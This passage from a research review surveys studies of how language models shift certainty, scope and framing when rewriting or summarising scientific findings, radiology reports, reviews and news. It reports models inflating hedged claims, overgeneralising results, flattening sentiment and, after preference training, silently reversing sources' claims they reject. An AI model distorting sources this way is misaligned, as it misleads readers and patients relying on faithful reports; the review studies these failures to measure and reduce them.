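To check the judge against people, Belem and colleagues recruited 138 people online and kept the answers of 129. Each compared 20 pairs from a set of 240, so each pair received about 11 judgments. Agreement among them was low, at about 0.25 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Pei and Jurgens had reached 0.67, but their raters went through several rounds of training and scored sentences chosen to cover a wide range of certainty, which is easier than telling apart two versions of the same finding.

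The researchers then measured how well each person's answers correlated with the average answer of everyone else. The typical correlation was 0.34, compared with 0.47 for the judge, so the judge predicts the average reader's answers better than a randomly chosen reader does. This is a fairly weak test because one untrained reader is a poor guide, but the average of about ten people is also noisy, which limits how high any judge could score.

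This affects every certainty figure that relies on the judge. A distortion rate of 40% means the judge marked a difference in 40% of pairs. In many of those pairs, some readers would see no difference, or the opposite one, so the verdict on any single pair deserves little weight.

Larger samples help with some of these problems, but they don't stop random errors from exaggerating how often models distort certainty and understating how strongly they lean in one direction. Suppose that out of 100 rewrites, 20 really gain certainty and 10 lose it, and that random errors add five false shifts in each direction. The measured rate of shifts rises from 30% to 40%, and the ratio of gains to losses falls from 2 to about 1.7. A finding that a model leans toward certainty is more reliable than the exact rate, unless the judge itself favors one direction.

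The participants also compared only scientific findings. Rates for medical text rest on the assumption that the judge works equally well there.

### Matching claims across whole documents

To measure a shift in a summary, someone first has to match the summary's claims to those in the original text. *Aligning Uncertainty* (Kolagar and Zarcone, 2024), an early attempt, used 150 articles and GPT-4 summaries that were less than a quarter as long. GPT-4 also tagged the expressions of uncertainty in both texts by type, such as limited knowledge ("it may be raining") or a condition ("if it rains"). A program then found the article passage most similar to each tagged part of the summary and checked whether that passage contained a tag of the same type.

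Of the 632 tagged expressions in the summaries, 426 had a match, so precision was 0.67. The matched passages contained 865 tagged expressions, so recall was 0.49. Low recall is not necessarily a fault, because a much shorter text has room for fewer hedges. The greater limitation is that a match requires the same type of uncertainty but not the same strength, so a summary that changed "may" to "probably" could still score as faithful. The tags were also unreliable. Two linguists judged 58.8% of GPT-4's first annotations correct. After they gave it corrections to learn from, it reached 80.4% on two new articles.

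For documents, Belem and colleagues had their judge find the claims that both texts share and compare how certainly each text states them. The judge doesn't score claims that appear in only one text, which keeps invented claims from counting as shifts but also leaves omissions unscored. If a source says in a separate sentence that the trial was too small, and the summary leaves that sentence out, the judge may see "may slow" in both texts and find no shift.

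This version of the judge has had much less testing. The researchers built 160 controlled pairs for medical reports but also used them to refine the judge's instructions, and they had no such set for academic abstracts. They describe the document results as initial evidence.

### Sentiment, slant and expert raters

None of these scores would register a change from "said" to "claimed" as a change in evaluation. To measure such changes, researchers can score the source and the report with a sentiment classifier, which rates how positive or negative a text sounds, or a slant classifier, which estimates the political side its wording favors. They then compare the two scores. Perez and colleagues (2025), for example, tracked sentiment and toxicity as models repeatedly rewrote text.

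Sentiment scores can easily reflect the subject of a text rather than its stance. "Memory loss" sounds negative whoever is speaking, and a summary can score as more negative just because it keeps the negative half of an article. A single score for a text also doesn't show whose judgment it reflects. If a report drops the researcher's "What a pity!" (neutralization) and adds its own "Worryingly" (editorialization, which means adding a judgment that the source did not make), its sentiment score might barely change.

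An expert who reads both the source and the report can notice a shift in stance or a misleading omission, and journalists have rated news assistants this way. But experts are slow and expensive, and they bring their own views of the topic. Raters who know that a machine wrote the report may also look harder for faults, so a careful study would mix in human-written reports without telling the raters which are which.

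### Other explanations for a high score

Even if the scores are accurate, the limits of the certainty scale could produce the inflation, since the least certain texts have the most room to gain certainty. To test this, Belem and colleagues ranked the source texts from least to most certain. Their judge compared the texts with one another, and a statistical model used the results to give each text a strength, λ. In the simplest form of this model, the chance that text *i* beats text *j* is λ*ᵢ* ÷ (λ*ᵢ* + λ*ⱼ*), so a text of strength 3 beats one of strength 1 three times in four. The researchers then compared how often the least certain quarter gained certainty with how often the most certain quarter lost it. If room on the scale were the only cause, the two rates should be similar, but for four of the five language models they were not.

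Length explains part of the inflation in certainty. In a regression, shorter outputs were more likely to gain certainty, but rewriting a finding as news still raised the odds after the researchers controlled for length. Among outputs within one word of the source's length, several models still inflated certainty in about half of their news rewrites.

A harder problem is that the judge may share the bias it is supposed to measure. If a model writes "shows" for "suggests" because its training has made the two nearly interchangeable, a similar model may not distinguish them, and the measured inflation will be too low. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty? (2024)* also found that model judges are biased against hedged wording when grading answers to questions, while human graders were almost equally accurate on weakly worded answers (87.0%) and the comparison group (87.3%). A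 model judge asked which summary is better might therefore favor the one that dropped the hedges. Asking which text sounds more certain, as Belem and colleagues did, avoids rewarding dropped hedges but doesn't guarantee an unbiased answer.

Repeating an analysis with a different kind of scorer is a partial check on the first scorer. Belem and colleagues repeated their sentence-level analysis with the classifier based on Wuehrl and colleagues' data. The rates were lower, but the differences between tasks and domains remained. The OpenAI models had scored well under an OpenAI judge, and the classifier ranked them in the same order, which makes favoritism by the judge a less likely explanation for their scores.

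General quality scores are a poor substitute for these measurements. *Preserving What Matters* (2026) reports that model judges give summaries scores within a narrow range, which makes good and bad ones hard to tell apart. It proposes checking separately whether each fact, question and named entity from the source survives in the summary. Such a checklist could also cover certainty, but only if certainty is added as its own item.

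### Scoring the reporting verb

No published measure appears to score the choice of reporting verb directly. The closest is the "modality consistency" check in *CREDENCE* (Tran, Mai and Le, 2026). One version of the check uses a list of 27 verbs. Tran, Mai and Le built it for programs that split long sentences into separate claims for fact-checking, not for judging stance. Their main score measures similarity of meaning and is designed to tolerate rewording, including rewording of reported speech. That suits fact-checking, but such a score could easily treat "said" and "claimed" as nearly equivalent.

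The verb classes suggest a direct measure that would give each verb two scores, one for how sure it makes the speaker sound and one for how far the reporter accepts the claim. On the second scale, "claimed" might be −1, "said" 0 and "discovered" +1. The scores should come from readers' ratings, because Degen and Tonhauser found that verbs differ by degree rather than falling into neat groups. The shift on each scale would be the report's score minus the source's. If the source is the speaker's own words, with no reporting verb, "said" could serve as the baseline.

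The measure would need a separate category for reports that drop the speaker, or it would repeat the mistake of the attribution rate. It would also need a human baseline for each field. It would miss presuppositions in noun phrases such as "the drug's effect on memory", which assumes that the drug has an effect. The obvious way to validate the measure is to change only the verb in a report, then ask readers how sure the speaker sounded and, separately, whether they believe the claim.

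## Rewriting experiments on certainty

Belem and colleagues ran the most detailed test so far of whether language models preserve certainty. Other researchers have run similar tests with clinical notes and summaries of research papers. They used different measures, so their figures are hard to compare directly, but most also found that models tend to make claims stronger.

### One sentence at a time

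Belem and colleagues first gave the models single sentences to rewrite. Of these, 397 were findings from published research in fields such as biology and psychology. The other 800 came from chest X-ray reports by radiologists at a Boston hospital. The researchers used a classifier to choose 400 radiology sentences that sounded certain, such as "The right lung is clear", and 400 that sounded uncertain, such as "Underlying consolidation would be difficult to exclude."

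For each scientific finding, the models wrote a one-sentence paraphrase and a one-sentence news version. They wrote the news version under instructions to imagine being a New York Times journalist. For each radiology sentence, they wrote a paraphrase and a plain-language version, with instructions to keep all the clinical information and add no interpretation. The five models were OpenAI's gpt-5.4-nano, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Alibaba's Qwen3 8B and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B.

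Each model changed the certainty of 30% to 49% of sentences on average across the four tasks. News rewriting caused the most distortion, from 44% of findings for gpt-5.4-nano to 75% for Gemini. On the radiology tasks, the rates ranged from 12.5% to 38%.

Most of the models inflated certainty 1.5 to 2 times as often as they deflated it. The ratios of inflation to deflation were:

| Model | Scientific findings | Radiology sentences |
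|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.4-nano | 0.9 | 3.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.5 | 1.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 1.7 | 1.5 |
| Qwen3 8B | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.0 | 0.6 |

Llama 3.3 and the smallest OpenAI model were exceptions. Neither showed an overall tendency to raise or lower the certainty of scientific findings. On radiology sentences, Llama 3.3 lowered certainty more often than it raised it, while the smallest OpenAI model had the strongest tendency of any model to raise it.

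One of the randomly chosen examples illustrates inflation. The source begins "These studies provide evidence that", followed by the claim that growth factors can help wounds regenerate. In the news versions, gpt-5.4-nano kept "provide evidence", Llama wrote that researchers "have found" the effect, and the other three models replaced the statement about evidence with a factive verb, writing that scientists or researchers "have discovered" it. This is only one sentence, and Belem and colleagues did not count reporting verbs, so it is weak evidence of how often models make this change.

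In another example, the source said that three in four participants "perceived" that some alcohol advertisements broke the advertising code. Claude wrote that they "identified" the advertisements as breaking it, which presents their opinion as correct. Claude also weakened some claims. One source pointed to the "remarkable efficacy" of a way of delivering cancer drugs, but Claude wrote that the method "shows promise".

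The limits of the certainty scale do not explain the models' tendency to inflate certainty. Each model except gpt-5.4-nano inflated 50% to 75% of the least certain quarter of the scientific findings but deflated only 20% to 50% of the most certain quarter. Claude and Gemini even inflated about a fifth of the most certain findings, which had little room to become more certain. In one paraphrase, Gemini changed "We show" to "Our analysis proves".

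### Larger models

These five models are mostly small and cheap, so Belem and colleagues also tested larger ones from three of the companies. The results for news rewriting, in percent of findings, were:

| Model | More certain | Less certain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.4-nano | 23.2 | 21.1 | 44.3 |
| gpt-5.4-mini | 15.1 | 24.4 | 39.5 |
| gpt-5.4 | 15.1 | 31.0 | 46.1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 49.6 | 25.2 | 74.8 |
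| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40.1 | 26.7 | 66.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 31.7 | 24.0 | 55.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 48.6 | 26.7 | 75.3 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 49.9 | 19.6 | 69.5 |

Larger models in the Claude family did better, almost entirely because they inflated findings less. The larger Gemini model made fewer changes overall but leaned further toward certainty. The full GPT-5.4 deflated findings twice as often as it inflated them. But when it paraphrased radiology sentences, it inflated 16.2% and deflated only 2.8%, so the direction a model leans in one task does not reliably predict how it leans in another.

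No published test appears to cover models released since mid-2026. The trend with size is too uneven to predict what newer models do.

### Whole documents

Because people usually ask models to rewrite more than one sentence, Belem and colleagues repeated the test with 500 research paper abstracts. All the abstracts dated from 2020, so they were almost certainly written by people. The models either paraphrased an abstract at about the same length or summarized it in one sentence.

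The models changed the certainty of 15% to 25% of the claims that appeared in both texts. This rate was lower than for single findings, but the models leaned much more strongly toward inflation, which was 3 to 11 times as common as deflation. Even gpt-5.4-nano and Llama 3.3 inflated claims more than three times as often as they deflated them. For 800 radiology reports, the rate of distortion was only 2% to 5%, and the ratio of inflation to deflation ranged from 0.9 to 4.6.

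These figures are less reliable than those for single sentences because they depend on the less tested version of the judge. The averages for abstracts also combine full-length paraphrases with one-sentence summaries, which leave little room for hedges, so the stronger lean toward certainty may come mainly from the summaries.

The closest independent replication used hospital documents. Du and colleagues asked Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and OpenAI's freely downloadable gpt-oss-120b to summarize each document for another clinician and to rewrite it for the patient. The models dropped 45% to 67% of the diagnoses and other tracked items. When they kept an item, they preserved its level of certainty only 34% to 46% of the time. They removed the uncertainty cue and stated the item as definite in 38% to 45% of cases, and added doubt in only 1% to 2%.

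This is a stronger lean than Belem and colleagues found in radiology, but Du and colleagues' method may exaggerate it. More than a third of the phrases they tracked are negations such as "no evidence of", so losing one does not always mean losing a hedge. The method can also miss plain-language equivalents, such as "we can't be sure yet". That would affect the versions for patients most, and these did score worse than the summaries for clinicians.

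### Repeated paraphrase

A text may go through a model several times, for example when someone summarizes a draft that a colleague has already polished with a chatbot. To imitate this, Belem and colleagues had each model paraphrase its own output for up to five rounds and compared every version with the original.

Most of the distortion in scientific findings appeared in the first round, but radiology sentences kept changing in later rounds. Claude Haiku 4.5 had inflated the certainty of 20% of the radiology sentences after one round and 40% after five, while the rate of deflation stayed nearly flat for all the models. In one chain, "There could be tiny pleural effusions" (fluid around the lungs) became "may be present" and later "are present". No single step in this chain looks like a serious error, but the last version reports a possible finding as a definite one.

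Among the radiology chains that the researchers examined sentence by sentence, those that had become more certain than the source rarely moved back, while those that had become less certain were more likely to change direction. This fits the expectation, based on Latour's account of repeated claims, that lost qualifiers seldom return. The models did not add more and more hedges.

Radiology sentences may drift for longer because they have more hedges to drop, with 4.8 uncertainty markers per 100 words against 1.5 in the scientific findings. But the two sets differ in many other ways, and after the first round the models had already changed the certainty of far more scientific findings than radiology sentences. Nobody has yet run the same chain with human writers, who might also drop hedges at each step.

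### Why models change certainty

Models inflated certainty in many rewrites that were as long as the source, so shortening is only part of the explanation. When Belem and colleagues made the models pick the most likely word every time, distortion rose by 9% to 20%, and most of the additional shifts were toward greater certainty. Random word choice is therefore not the cause. If "shows" is a model's most likely next word and "suggests" is second, the model will sometimes write "suggests" when it chooses randomly, but will always write "shows" when it has to pick the most likely word.

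The models also seem to understand hedges. Du and colleagues showed Gemini 2.5 Flash short passages and asked it how certain a particular diagnosis was. It chose the right one of five levels 78% of the time, though it had trouble telling "probable" from "possible". It was much worse at preserving such distinctions when summarizing or simplifying the text.

#### The model's own belief

A model might make a claim sound more certain because it agrees with the claim. To test this, Belem and colleagues asked the models whether they supported or opposed each scientific finding, and how strongly, then compared the answers with the shifts in certainty. The correlation was about −0.1 on Kendall's tau, which runs from −1 to 1. In a random pair of findings, the one the model supported more was also the more inflated one only about 45% of the time, so agreement explains almost none of the inflation in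 this set.

Models report a claim less faithfully when it contradicts something they firmly accept as true. In *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026) wrote 940 pairs of documents and asked 22 versions of various models to summarize them. The documents in each pair were identical except that one made a claim models accept and the other made a conflicting claim. Every model reported the claims it accepted more faithfully, by 4 to 32 percentage points. The failures included summaries that changed a source's "confirmed" to "claims" or "alleges", which both lowers certainty and distances the writer from the source.

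The two results are compatible if only strong beliefs have an effect. The gap that Zahraei and colleagues measured was close to zero for political, moral and unsettled scientific questions, on which models have no strong beliefs. Many of the findings in the other study are about obscure matters, such as how eating walnuts affects the genes active in a tumor. A model is unlikely to have a strong belief about those that would lead it to correct the finding.

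#### Genre habits

Models may also imitate the style of the genre they are writing in. Science news tends to sound confident, while radiologists have established phrases for degrees of doubt. This would explain why distortion was highest in news rewriting and lower in radiology. *Effects of Transcript Compression on LLM-based Medical Misinformation Detection* (2026) reports that when a model summarized transcripts of Japanese YouTube videos, conversational hedges became rarer and formal ones slightly more common. The summaries had fewer hedges overall, but part of the change was a shift from spoken to written style.

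Genre does not fully explain these shifts. The models changed the certainty of about half of the scientific findings even when the prompt asked for a paraphrase without mentioning news. Most of the full GPT-5.4's shifts in news writing were also toward caution, so if genre were the cause, it must have learned a different idea of journalism than Claude and Gemini did.

#### Post-training

After a model has learned to predict text, developers train it further to give answers that people like, a stage called post-training. If the people who compare answers prefer decisive ones, the model may learn to sound decisive even when it is reporting someone else's doubt. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) found that a preference for confident wording in answers to questions emerged at this stage, but they did not test rewriting.

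Zahraei and colleagues tested a form of rewriting at different stages of training. In Tulu 3 70B, an open model whose developers published its intermediate versions, the gap between accepted and rejected claims was 4 points after the model had learned from example answers. It rose to 31 points after preference training, in which the model learns from pairs of answers with one marked as better. On documents about health, science and social bias, the share of summaries that reversed the source's claim without saying so rose from 6% to 47%, while the share that only hedged the claim rose from 2% to 5%.

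So post-training can make a model report claims less faithfully. But this experiment tested claims that the model rejects and mostly found reversals, so it does not show that post-training makes models inflate ordinary findings. A direct test would run Belem and colleagues' tasks on the published intermediate versions of a model such as Tulu 3 and check at which stage the lean appears.

### Telling a model to preserve certainty

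Belem and colleagues tested the simplest remedy, which is to ask models to report findings faithfully. They added three instructions, one at a time, to the prompts for scientific findings: preserve the meaning, do not hallucinate, and preserve the degree of certainty. With all three, average distortion across the models fell from 50.6% to 40.1% for paraphrases and from 64.3% to 41.9% for news.

The first two instructions reduced inflation and deflation about equally. Only the instruction about certainty removed the lean toward inflation, lowering the ratio of inflation to deflation in paraphrases from 1.4 to 1.0. About 19 in every 100 paraphrases were still inflated, and about 21 were deflated.

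A likely reason is that the instruction is the same for every sentence. It can make a model more cautious in general, but it does not identify which words in a given sentence express doubt. A more cautious model will stop overstating some sentences and weaken others it would have left alone, so the average shift moves to zero while individual errors remain. This helps someone who analyzes thousands of rewrites and cares only about the average, but is little help to someone reading a single rewrite.

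Some of the remaining 40% is probably false alarms by the judge, but much of the distortion seems to survive the instruction.

Du and colleagues got larger gains on hospital documents with an instruction to keep hedged statements hedged. It raised the share of items with the right level of certainty by 7 to 19 percentage points, but the best result was only 62.5%. Zahraei and colleagues found that an instruction to report the source faithfully helped most models but made 5 of 15 worse. Without it, one of these five, Gemma 3 12B, had often reported a claim accurately and then added a separate note that it was false. The instruction forbade adding any opinion, which ruled out these notes and left only less honest ways to disagree.

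Belem and colleagues suggest comparing each rewrite with its source and rejecting those that change the certainty. This should work better, but they have not tested it. Training can also help. When Zahraei and colleagues repeated one model's preference training with the faithful summaries marked as better, the gap between accepted and rejected claims fell from 21.6 to 10.7 points.

### From the people in a trial to people in general

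A summary can also overstate a finding by widening its scope. Suppose a paper reports that "patients who took the drug lost less memory than those who did not", and a summary says "The drug may slow memory loss". The added "may" could make the summary sound less certain than the paper, but the summary makes a claim about the drug in general, while the paper described only the people in one trial.

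Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, looked for such changes in 4,900 summaries by 10 models. The sources were 200 abstracts and 100 full articles from leading journals such as *Nature* and *The Lancet*. Two specialists read each text and marked it as general if its conclusions did any of these things:

- made an unqualified statement about a whole category, such as "parental warmth is protective", which linguists call a generic
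- described results in the present tense instead of the past
- recommended an action

A summary counted as an overgeneralization if it did one of these things where the original did not.

Over all the abstracts, the odds that a text contained a general conclusion were twice as high for the models' summaries as for the originals. The models differed a great deal. Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 contained a general conclusion. The numbers for summaries of the same abstracts were:

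| Model | Simple request | Request to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 24 |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 87 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 80 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89 | 93 |

Claude did best on scope, and none of its three versions differed significantly from the original abstracts. Llama 3.3 did worst, although it was one of the least biased models in the tests of certainty, so scope and certainty are evidently separate problems.

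In one example, an abstract said that a diabetes drug "was superior to placebo" in young people over 26 weeks. Llama called it "an effective and safe treatment option" for them, omitting the comparison with placebo, the 26-week period and the doses.

#### Why asking for accuracy backfired

Across the models, telling them not to introduce any inaccuracies nearly doubled the odds of a general conclusion compared with a simple request. Peters and Chin-Yee compare this to telling people not to think of a pink elephant, but they have not tested that explanation. A simpler explanation for some of the increase could be that the prompt led models to write longer summaries. A text counted as general if it contained at least one general conclusion, so a longer summary had more chances to qualify, and their analysis did not control for length.

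They tried only three prompts. One outside commentator quoted in Live Science's *AI chatbots oversimplify scientific studies and gloss over critical details* thought more work on the prompts might have improved or clarified the results. Belem and colleagues found that naming the quality to preserve worked better than a general request, so a prompt like "keep the findings in the past tense and say who took part" might do better than "be accurate".

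The two studies also found different effects of randomness. Peters and Chin-Yee found that the odds of a general conclusion were 76% lower when the models always chose the most likely word, whereas Belem and colleagues found more distortion in that setting. The studies used different models and measured different features, so both results may be right. But Peters and Chin-Yee advise turning off randomness, which may reduce overgeneralization while worsening the distortion that Belem and colleagues measured.

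#### How serious is a change of scope?

Some of these changes are harmless. English speakers routinely use the present tense for results they accept, and "is associated with" in place of "was associated with" will mislead few readers. Peters and Chin-Yee did not judge whether the evidence justified a general conclusion. They argue, reasonably, that a person who asks only for a summary should get the scope of the original, but their rates therefore include trivial changes along with dangerous ones.

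*Generics in science communication* (2026) compared how laypeople, scientists and language models interpret generic statements, and found that models associate generic wording with a wider scope and stronger evidence. A model may therefore produce summaries that the scientists who did the research would consider too broad.

In Utrecht University's *Most leading chatbots routinely exaggerate science findings*, Chin-Yee suggests that models overgeneralize because they learn from scientists, who often generalize too far in their own papers. Peters adds that the people who rate answers during training may prefer ones that sound widely applicable. Learned habits and post-training are also the two suspected causes of shifts in certainty, and the evidence is equally indirect in both cases.

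A similar change occurs outside science. Hagar, Agustianto and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Not Wrong, But Untrue*, gave ChatGPT, Gemini and Google's NotebookLM up to 300 documents about legal and political disputes over TikTok and asked the kinds of questions a reporter might ask. They found at least one unsupported statement in 30% of the answers. The models often described a source in ways the documents did not support, or turned one party's opinion into a general statement. Most of the errors involved no invented names or numbers.

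### When the source is already overstated

All these experiments compare the rewrite with its source, so they miss any exaggeration in the source itself. This matters for abstracts, which are often the only part of a paper that a model can read for free. Thelwall (2026), in *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?*, had gpt-oss-120b rate how strongly the abstract, discussion and conclusion each stated the main result in about 14,000 papers from eight journals of a single publisher.

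In six of the journals, the claim was stronger in the abstract than in the discussion, where authors usually describe the weaknesses of their work. The exceptions were the humanities and social science journals. A faithful summary of an abstract would therefore often sound more certain than the body of the paper. The evidence is limited, because Thelwall used one model as the only rater and did not test any summaries. But if the result holds, a model that overstates the claims in an abstract adds to exaggeration that was already there.

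### Are people any better?

People exaggerate at later stages too. *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases* (Sumner et al., 2014) compared 462 press releases from British universities with the papers they described. A third of the releases made a stronger claim about cause and effect than the paper did, and 40% gave more direct advice. When a release overstated a causal claim, 81% of the news stories based on it did too, compared with 18% when the release was accurate. This suggests that journalists often passed on exaggerations that started at the university.

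Pei and Jurgens reach a more favorable conclusion about journalists. They studied nearly 129,000 news stories and found that the stories tend to sound less certain than the abstracts they cover, though their measure may miss some increases in certainty. They also found that some journalists write with similar certainty whether a study appeared in a leading journal or an obscure one, according to the University of Michigan School of Information's *UMSI researchers find journalists temper (un)certainty in science communications* (2022). The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because advice and causal claims can become stronger without any change in hedging.

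Peters and Chin-Yee compared models' summaries of medical papers with the short summaries in *NEJM Journal Watch*, which experts write for other experts. The odds of a general conclusion were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries as in the experts' summaries of the same 100 articles. The experts' summaries did not differ significantly from the original articles in this respect. People can therefore do the task well, but these experts were unusually careful writers. Press officers, who have a reason to promote the research, might have done no better than the models.

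Belem and colleagues also applied their judge to the human-written news sentences paired with their scientific findings. It detected a change in certainty in 23.9% of them, compared with 44% to 75% of the news versions written by the five models. They present this only as a rough check, because the journalists were not given the same task. A journalist may have read the whole paper or interviewed the researchers, and so had good reason to express more or less certainty than a single sentence from the paper does.

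The choice of sentences probably also favors the journalists. The set included only findings whose news sentence human raters had judged a close match, which would exclude many of the loosest reports. The models' rewrites were not screened this way.

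## Summarization experiments on evaluation and framing

A summary can preserve how sure a speaker sounds and still change what readers think of the speaker or the event. For example, newspapers might describe the same reduction in housing benefit as a "reform" or as "cuts", and report that a councillor "warned" or "complained" about it. "Reform" suggests an improvement, and "complained" suggests a grievance that readers need not take seriously. Researchers call this framing, which means selecting and wording facts so that one interpretation stands out.

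Several groups have tested whether models' summaries are framed differently from their sources or from summaries written by people. Most found frequent differences, but they disagree about the direction, partly because they used different classifiers.

### Three ways to change a judgment

Suppose the councillor told a public meeting:

> "These cuts will put families on the street. The new money for hostels is welcome, but it is nowhere near enough."

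A summarizer can change a speaker's evaluation by choosing what to include. "The councillor welcomed the new money for hostels" is accurate and even uses the councillor's own word, but by omitting the councillor's objections, it makes an opponent of the policy sound like a supporter.

Replacing words can instead keep a speaker's prediction but change the name of the policy. In "The councillor said that the reform would put families on the street", "the reform" is the government's term. A blander term, such as "changes to housing benefit", doesn't solve the problem because it leaves out the fact that payments fell.

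The reporting verb can also judge the speaker, as "complained" would here. "Warned" would instead make the danger sound more real.

Selection is the easiest of these to study separately, because researchers can check which parts of a source appear in the summary. *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries* (2025) reports that when models summarized a whole European Parliament debate at once, they under-represented speakers from the middle of the debate. They also represented speakers less faithfully when there was relatively little training text in the speaker's language, even when the models worked from the Parliament's official translations. A summary could therefore underplay a politician's views because of when they spoke or which language they used.

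Models can also editorialize. Some of the unsupported statements Hagar and colleagues found confidently described speakers' intentions. No published summarization experiment appears to isolate the effect of the reporting verb, and most measure the combined effect of everything that changed.

### Interviews and product reviews

In *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?*, Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues (2025) had four models summarize 1,000 interviews from the American broadcasters NPR and CNN and 1,000 Amazon reviews of electronics. GPT-4o-mini then labeled each source and each summary as positive, neutral or negative. The researchers counted the framing as changed if a summary's label differed from its source's.

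On the reviews, the framing changed in 14.5% to 16% of summaries for three of the models and in 34.5% for Phi-3-mini, a small model from Microsoft. On the interviews, the rates were 21.9% to 26.2%. The changes went in these directions, in percent of summaries:

| Model | Reviews: toward neutral | Reviews: away from neutral | Interviews: toward neutral | Interviews: away from neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
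| GPT-3.5-turbo | 11.3 | 3.1 | 13.1 | 11.5 |
| Llama 3 8B | 9.5 | 2.9 | 11.2 | 10.6 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 9.9 | 2.4 | 12.2 | 9.7 |
| Phi-3-mini | 28.1 | 2.4 | 15.5 | 9.9 |

The remaining changes were reversals between positive and negative, which were rare.

On reviews, every model shifted toward neutral much more often than away from it. The most common change was from positive to neutral, so the summaries mostly lost praise. On interviews, three of the models shifted toward neutral about as often as away from it, and the small differences could be due to chance. Only Phi-3-mini clearly shifted toward neutral more often on both reviews and interviews.

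The exact rates are doubtful because the judge makes mistakes. On 500 reviews, its labels matched the customers' star ratings 92% of the time. If it mislabeled 8% of the reviews and, independently, 8% of the summaries, its labels would differ in about 15% of pairs even if no summary had changed anything. That is roughly the rate of change reported for three of the models. The number of falsely detected changes is probably lower, since when the judge mislabels a review, it is likely to mislabel the summary in the same way. Alessa and colleagues did not check the judge on interviews.

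For reviews, the direction of the shift is more believable than its measured rate. Random labeling mistakes should turn "neutral" into "positive" about as often as "positive" into "neutral", but the models' summaries lost praise at least two and a half times as often as they gained it. A judge that tends to call short texts neutral could still produce this pattern.

One example shows how hard the labels are to interpret. A customer praised a tablet as "fun" and "useful", listed its faults and ended up returning it. GPT-3.5-turbo's summary kept some praise for the apps and most of the complaints, but left out that the tablet was fast, light and attractive. The judge called the review neutral and the summary negative. The summary's wording is no harsher than the customer's, so the change comes from which points it kept. But a person might well have called the review negative too, and then the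 label would have stayed the same.

Telling the models to preserve the original sentiment had inconsistent effects. With this instruction, the share of review summaries that changed the framing fell from 34.5% to 25.5% for Phi-3-mini but rose from 14.9% to 24.0% for Llama 3.2. All four models date from 2024 or earlier and are far weaker than current ones, so the rates and the instruction's effect may not hold today.

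### Does training flatten emotion?

Preference training could teach a model to remove emotion if the people rating its output prefer even-toned answers. Krasitskii, Gelbukh and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Why Summaries Turn Neutral* by comparing summaries of Reddit posts and news articles from Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B before and after preference training. They report that the variance in the summaries' sentiment scores fell by 30% to 40%, meaning that fewer summaries sounded strongly positive or negative. Three people who compared 50 pairs also found the summaries from the trained models more neutral.

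In a companion paper, *Multilingual Sentiment-Aware Text Summarization* (2026), the same group compared summaries with their sources in eight languages. The variance was lower in the summaries than in the sources, by 25% for English and about 38% for Hungarian.

Both results suggest neutralization, but the details are hard to reconcile. The detailed figures in the first paper imply reductions in emotion of 12% to 65%, depending on how strongly training penalizes the model for moving away from its earlier version. That earlier version wrote more emotional summaries, so a stronger penalty should have preserved more emotion. Krasitskii and colleagues instead report that it removed more, and they attribute most of the loss to the penalty. Their explanation needs independent confirmation.

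*AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias* (Xia, Batorski and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence for neutralization. The browsers' summaries toned down the anger in 56.1% of angry news articles and added anger to only 2.3% of the others.

### Framed or not framed

Pastorino and Moosavi (2025), in *Frame In, Frame Out*, asked whether models frame the news more often than people do. They collected 15,499 summaries by 27 systems, ranging from small older models to GPT-4 and Claude. The systems had summarized BBC articles that already had a one-sentence summary written by a person.

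Three OpenAI models voted on whether each summary was framed, meaning that it presented the article through a recognizable interpretation. A summary could do this through emphasis, omission, loaded wording or blame. A linguist also labeled 320 of the systems' summaries, consulting a second expert on doubtful cases. When the models voted "framed", the experts agreed 77.8% of the time, but they also considered 16.3% of the summaries voted "not framed" to be framed.

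Pastorino and Moosavi used these percentages to correct the totals. If the models call 60 of 100 summaries framed, the corrected estimate is

60 × 0.778 + 40 × 0.163 ≈ 53 framed summaries.

The correction keeps every estimate between 16.3% and 77.8%, so it makes the differences between systems look smaller than a raw count would. It also assumes that the voting models make the same mistakes on every system and on human writing, although the experts labeled no human-written summaries.

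By this measure, people framed about 53% of their summaries of political news and 31% of those about health and science. Nearly all the larger models exceeded the human rate on politics, and many also exceeded it on health and science. Training a model on the BBC summaries lowered its rate by about 8 to 19 percentage points. This suggests the higher rates are partly a matter of style, which a developer can change.

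Length may explain some of the gap between models and people. The framed texts averaged 147 words and the others 83, and a longer text has more room for an interpretation. The correlation was weak, however, at 0.19.

The benchmark's example of a framed summary is about mislabeled meat. The human summary reported that, according to a study, sellers in South Africa had passed off donkey, water buffalo and goat as burgers and sausages. A system wrote that the country "has been hit by a growing scandal". "Scandal" is a judgment, and the system also left out the study. But if the article described a scandal, the system may have preserved its framing better than the person did. The benchmark can't show whether this happened because it compares models' summaries with human ones, not with the articles.

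Its labels also don't record which side the framing favored, so a summary that calls a policy "long-overdue reform" and one that calls it "savage cuts" both count as framed. The results show that large models framed the news more often than the BBC's writers, but not in which direction.

### Left, right and center

Two studies from 2026 did look for a political direction and reached nearly opposite conclusions.

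Huang, Maab and Yamagishi (2026), in *When Bigger Isn't Better*, tested summaries that combine several articles about the same event. They collected 742 articles about 181 events, with left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning outlets covering each one, and gave them to 13 freely downloadable models from Google, Meta and Alibaba. They scored each summary on five measures:

- the share of its sentences with a neutral tone
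- the gap between the most and least represented political leanings
- how far its mix of leanings departed from that of the articles
- the share of people, places and organizations that it retained
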